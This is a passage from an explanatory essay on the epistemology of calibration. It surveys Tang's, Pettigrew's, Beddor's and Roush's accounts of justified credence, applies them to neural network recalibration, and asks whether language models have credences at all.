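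Tang also rejects the idea that credences should always match the objective probability of the proposition itself. Suppose we know that Jack tells the truth 60% of the time, and we know nothing else about what he has just told us. A credence of 0.6 in each of his claims seems justified, even if each claim already has an objective probability of 0 or 1.

Tang's solution is to look at how often a proposition is true when the person has a given ground. In Pettigrew's statement of the account, a credence x in a proposition X is justified if it rests on a ground g and

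P(X | the person has g) ≈ x

The same must hold for any fuller ground the person has. For example, suppose half the balls are white and someone sees that ball 73 is one of them. That person can't justify a credence of 0.5 that ball 73 is white by considering only its number and the proportion of white balls.

B's credence of 0.5 is now justified if B knew only that half the statements were true, but not if B ignored evidence that separated the two groups. Dunn would rate B as perfectly reliable in both cases. C and the repaired A are also unjustified in their credence of 0.7 if they had evidence showing which of those statements were more likely to be true. Temperature scaling can't fix this because it gives all those statements the same credence.

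The grouping-loss method of Perez-Lebel and colleagues checks whether a network's internal features contain information that its confidence doesn't reflect. If those features count as grounds, the method comes close to testing Tang's condition.

Pettigrew objects to Tang's requirement about fuller grounds with an example. Two people have a credence of 0.5 that a die landed on an even number, and both base it only on knowing that the die is fair. One then hears that it landed on 2 or 3. The other hears the equivalent in two separate pieces, that the number was below 4 and that it was above 1. Given only "below 4", the chance of an even number is 1/3, so the second person fails Tang's condition and the first doesn't. Pettigrew thinks they deserve the same verdict.

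He therefore separates two senses of justification. A credence is doxastically justified if it is right for the ground the person used, and propositionally justified if it is right for all the evidence the person had. If B ignored useful evidence, its 0.5 is doxastically but not propositionally justified.

### Why care about matching frequencies?

If we describe processes by their grounds, Dunn's account and Tang's are equivalent. A process that gives credence x to X on ground g has only one output, x. It is calibrated if X is true in a fraction x of the similar situations where the person has g, which is Tang's condition.

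Pettigrew objects that neither account explains why anyone should want justified credences. A credence could match many other quantities, such as the fraction of people with that ground who form any credence in X, but nobody would value that match. If Seidenfeld is right, calibration can't be the goal in itself either.

Pettigrew starts from accuracy instead. A higher credence in a truth is more accurate, and so is a lower credence in a falsehood. On his account, a credence is justified if no alternative has noticeably higher expected accuracy given the ground it is based on. If the probability of X on that ground is 0.7, the best credence in X under any strictly proper scoring rule is 0.7.

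The justified credences are the same as before, but we now have a reason to want them. A's credence of 0.9 has an expected penalty 0.04 higher than a credence of 0.7 would, and recalibration removes that excess. C also scores 0.04 better than B, but because C has better grounds. If B had no better grounds available, B and C are equally justified.

Halim's case shows how origin matters on this view. Suppose only 60% of days are sunny, and his wishes have no connection with the weather. His credence of 0.9 then has an expected penalty 0.09 higher than a credence of 0.6 would. If Halim recalibrates and says 0.6 whenever he wishes for sun, his credence becomes justified for its ground, but the new credence just matches the overall frequency of sunny days. Recalibration can therefore make a credence justified in this sense even when its ground, here a wish, isn't worth having.

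### The credences a forecaster starts with

Dunn, Tang and Pettigrew assess credences one at a time. Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, points out that a person could therefore violate Bayesian rules and still be fully justified on all three accounts. Those rules require credences to obey the probability axioms and to change by conditionalization, so that a person's credence in X after learning e equals their old P(X | e).

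Bayesian rules leave the starting credences, or priors, largely open. Beddor's example is Ira, who has coherent credences but is certain from the start that the moon is made of green cheese. No evidence consistent with this belief can make him less certain. Beddor proposes that a prior is justified only if its average accuracy across relevantly similar situations is high enough, and Ira's prior doesn't meet this condition. Beddor suggests setting the threshold at the highest accuracy the person can achieve.

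Under any strictly proper measure of accuracy, the best prior for a proposition equals the fraction of similar situations in which it is true. Beddor also proves that the most accurate set of priors always obeys the probability axioms. A person can violate these axioms even with a perfect credence in p. If p is true in every similar situation, someone who gives 1 to p and 0.1 to its negation has the best credence in p, but the two credences are incoherent because they sum to more than 1.

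The network that started from a 50% chance of disease, when only 10% of patients are ill, had this kind of problem with its prior. If we treat the patients as the similar situations and measure accuracy as 1 minus the Brier score, a prior of 0.5 has an average accuracy of 0.75 and a prior of 0.1 has an average accuracy of 0.91. Platt scaling in effect replaces the 0.5 prior with the 0.1 prior.

A and B both have an accuracy of 0.75, but they may deserve different verdicts if we extend Beddor's threshold from priors to forecasts. B may be unable to do better, while A could reach 0.79 by changing its numbers. Whether A was able to do this depends on whether the engineer's correction counts as one of A's abilities, so the generality problem arises again.

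### Correcting by your own calibration curve

A person who finds out that they are overconfident can do for themselves what an engineer does for a network. Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, argues that rationality requires it. Her starting point is a calibration curve:

PR(q | P(q) = x) = y

Here P is the person's credence, PR is objective probability, and y is how likely q is to be true when the person gives it credence x. For A, y is 0.7 when x is 0.9.

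The argument has three steps.

1. Suppose you learn that your credence in q is x, and that q has an objective probability of y when you have that credence. Together these seem to imply that the objective probability of q is y.
2. According to the Principal Principle, which David Lewis formulated for chance, your credence should match what you take the objective probability to be. Therefore P(q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y.
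3. If you update by conditionalization, your new credence in q is y.

The first step has a gap, because the two facts don't strictly imply that the unconditional probability of q is y. Roush avoids it with a more general principle:

P(q | B and PR(q | B) = y) = y

If B is true, and q has a probability of y given B, your credence in q should be y. Letting B be the fact that your credence is x gives the result needed for step 2. The argument also requires that you are coherent, know your own credence and have no other information that overrides the curve. For instance, if you have already learned that q is false, your calibration curve no longer matters.

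A person with A's curve should therefore change 0.9 to 0.7, which is what temperature scaling does. Roush adds that the cause of the miscalibration does not affect the correction or its justification. A doctor may be overconfident after a night without sleep, and another person may be underconfident because of their upbringing. Each should move to the value on their curve, even if that means becoming more confident.

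In the general principle, B can be a fact about something other than your own mind, such as the fact that a network has given a diagnosis a score of 0.9. If 70% of diagnoses with that score are right, a doctor who knows this should have a credence of 0.7 in the diagnosis. Her credence can be justified even if nothing inside the network is.

Real people rarely know their curve exactly, so Roush also gives a version for uncertain information. A pilot is 99% sure that she has enough fuel for another 50 miles. She then notices that she is at 10,500 feet, where a lack of oxygen can impair judgement without the person noticing. Suppose she now thinks there is a 50% chance that her credence is reliable, and otherwise has no idea what the right probability is, which averages out at 0.5. Her new credence should be

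0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.745

If the chance that her credence is unreliable rises to 70%, her credence falls to about 0.65. If she had started at 0.7 instead of 0.99, a 50% chance of unreliability would have lowered her credence only to 0.6.

### Objections to correcting by a curve

Roush's curve is specific to one person and one proposition. But a single proposition about one patient gives only one outcome, so a curve estimated from data has to combine similar cases. Suppose the diagnoses a doctor makes with 90% confidence are right 70% of the time overall, 85% of the time for embolisms and 55% of the time after a night without sleep. If she is 90% confident that a patient has an embolism after a night without sleep, none of these figures is clearly the right replacement for her 90%.

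The cause of the miscalibration matters when estimating the curve. Roush agrees, and denies only that it matters once the curve is known. If the doctor knows that lack of sleep explains most of her mistakes, she has a reason to use the third figure. Similarly, an engineer may have to decide whether a temperature fitted on one set of questions will work on another. Knowing why the network was overconfident may help the engineer predict whether the error will be the same on the new questions.

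Another objection is that correcting credences one at a time can make them incoherent, as it does with a network's forecasts of three exclusive outcomes. This happens because each of Roush's corrections conditions on a different fact. Conditioning on all the facts at once keeps the credences coherent, but Roush's rule doesn't determine what they should then be.

A forecaster who updates on each day's outcome has a related problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt* cite Dawid's result that such a forecaster becomes incoherent if they revise merely because a finite record suggests miscalibration, however strongly. A coherent forecaster's 0.9 for tomorrow already takes the whole record into account, so changing it to 0.7 because of that record would mean abandoning their own conditional probability. Roush's approach avoids this by treating the forecaster's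 reliability as a separate uncertain quantity and the record as evidence about it.

Some philosophers also see a conflict with conditionalization. Suppose the pilot's readings and simple arithmetic prove that she has enough fuel. A fully coherent person who knows the readings has a credence of 1, and conditionalization can never lower a credence of 1. News about thin air therefore can't change it, although a sensible pilot would check her sums. One proposal for resolving the conflict is to treat the news as information about the pilot's own state at that moment as well as the fuel. Roush derives her rule from conditionalization, but the derivation works only for people whose credences leave room for doubt.

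### Responding to the evidence

Evidentialists hold that a credence is justified if it fits the person's evidence and is based on it. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* shows how this view can conflict with calibration. Anton and Ana have the same evidence about q. Anton reasons correctly and concludes that q is true, while Ana reasons badly and concludes that it is false. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time.

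Under a simple calibration rule, Ana and Anton should each be 60% confident in their own conclusion, and Ana is as rational as Anton. Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz prefer a rule under which both should be 60% confident in q, because the evidence supports q. Anton gets credit for reasoning well under this rule, but Ana can't follow it without first noticing her mistake. Roush's rule starts from the credence a person actually has, so Ana can apply it, but doing so doesn't correct her reasoning about q.

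A recalibrated network that still reacts too strongly to every symptom is in a similar position to Ana. An evidentialist can object to how it responds to the symptoms and still accept the credence of a doctor who relies on its corrected output of 0.7. The doctor has different evidence, the network's score and its track record, and 0.7 fits that evidence well.

Calibration and conditionalization are more closely connected from the point of view of someone who trusts their own credences. As Dunn notes, Marc Lange's 1999 paper focuses on people who believe they are calibrated, whether or not they are. For example, a doctor might believe that 50 of 100 patients are ill, that 40 will test positive, and that 30 of those 40 are ill. If she assigns one credence in illness to everyone who tests positive and another to everyone else, she can expect to be calibrated only if those credences are 30/40,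 or 0.75, and 20/60, or about 0.33, which are the values conditionalization gives.

However, she would still expect to be calibrated if she ignored the test and gave everyone 0.5. Wanting to be calibrated gives her a reason to choose particular numbers if she uses the test, but no reason to use it. A Bayesian critic can therefore accept that B's forecasts are calibrated and still object that B learned something and didn't update on it.

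### Whether language models have credences

All of this assumes that the forecaster has credences to assess. Keeling and Street doubt that experiments on language models establish what those credences are. They argue that even if models have credences, researchers' techniques may not detect them.

A model's stated probabilities can disagree with its token probabilities, as Qwen3-32B's did. If the model has a single credence in each answer, at least one of the two methods often gets it wrong. Recalibrating both sets of numbers could make each match the frequencies, but we still wouldn't know which was closer to the model's credence, if either was.

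Dawid's principle applies to any sequence of probabilities, so it doesn't depend on whether their origin matters. Neither do Seidenfeld's objections to calibration scores. Dunn's measure of reliability works for any process that outputs numbers, but calling those numbers justified credences is a further claim.

Tang's account depends much more on the answer, because he takes grounds to be psychological states, such as an experience or a memory. Pettigrew's account also needs a credence and a ground for it, and Beddor's needs an agent with priors. The evidentialist's complaint about how a network responds to symptoms assumes the network has evidence and forms credences from it. If it doesn't, its overreaction is a fault in an instrument, not a failure of rationality.

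A model can follow Roush's rule only if it has a credence to correct. But a doctor can apply the general version of the rule to a network's outputs whether or not the network believes anything, just as she can correct for a thermometer that reads two degrees too high.
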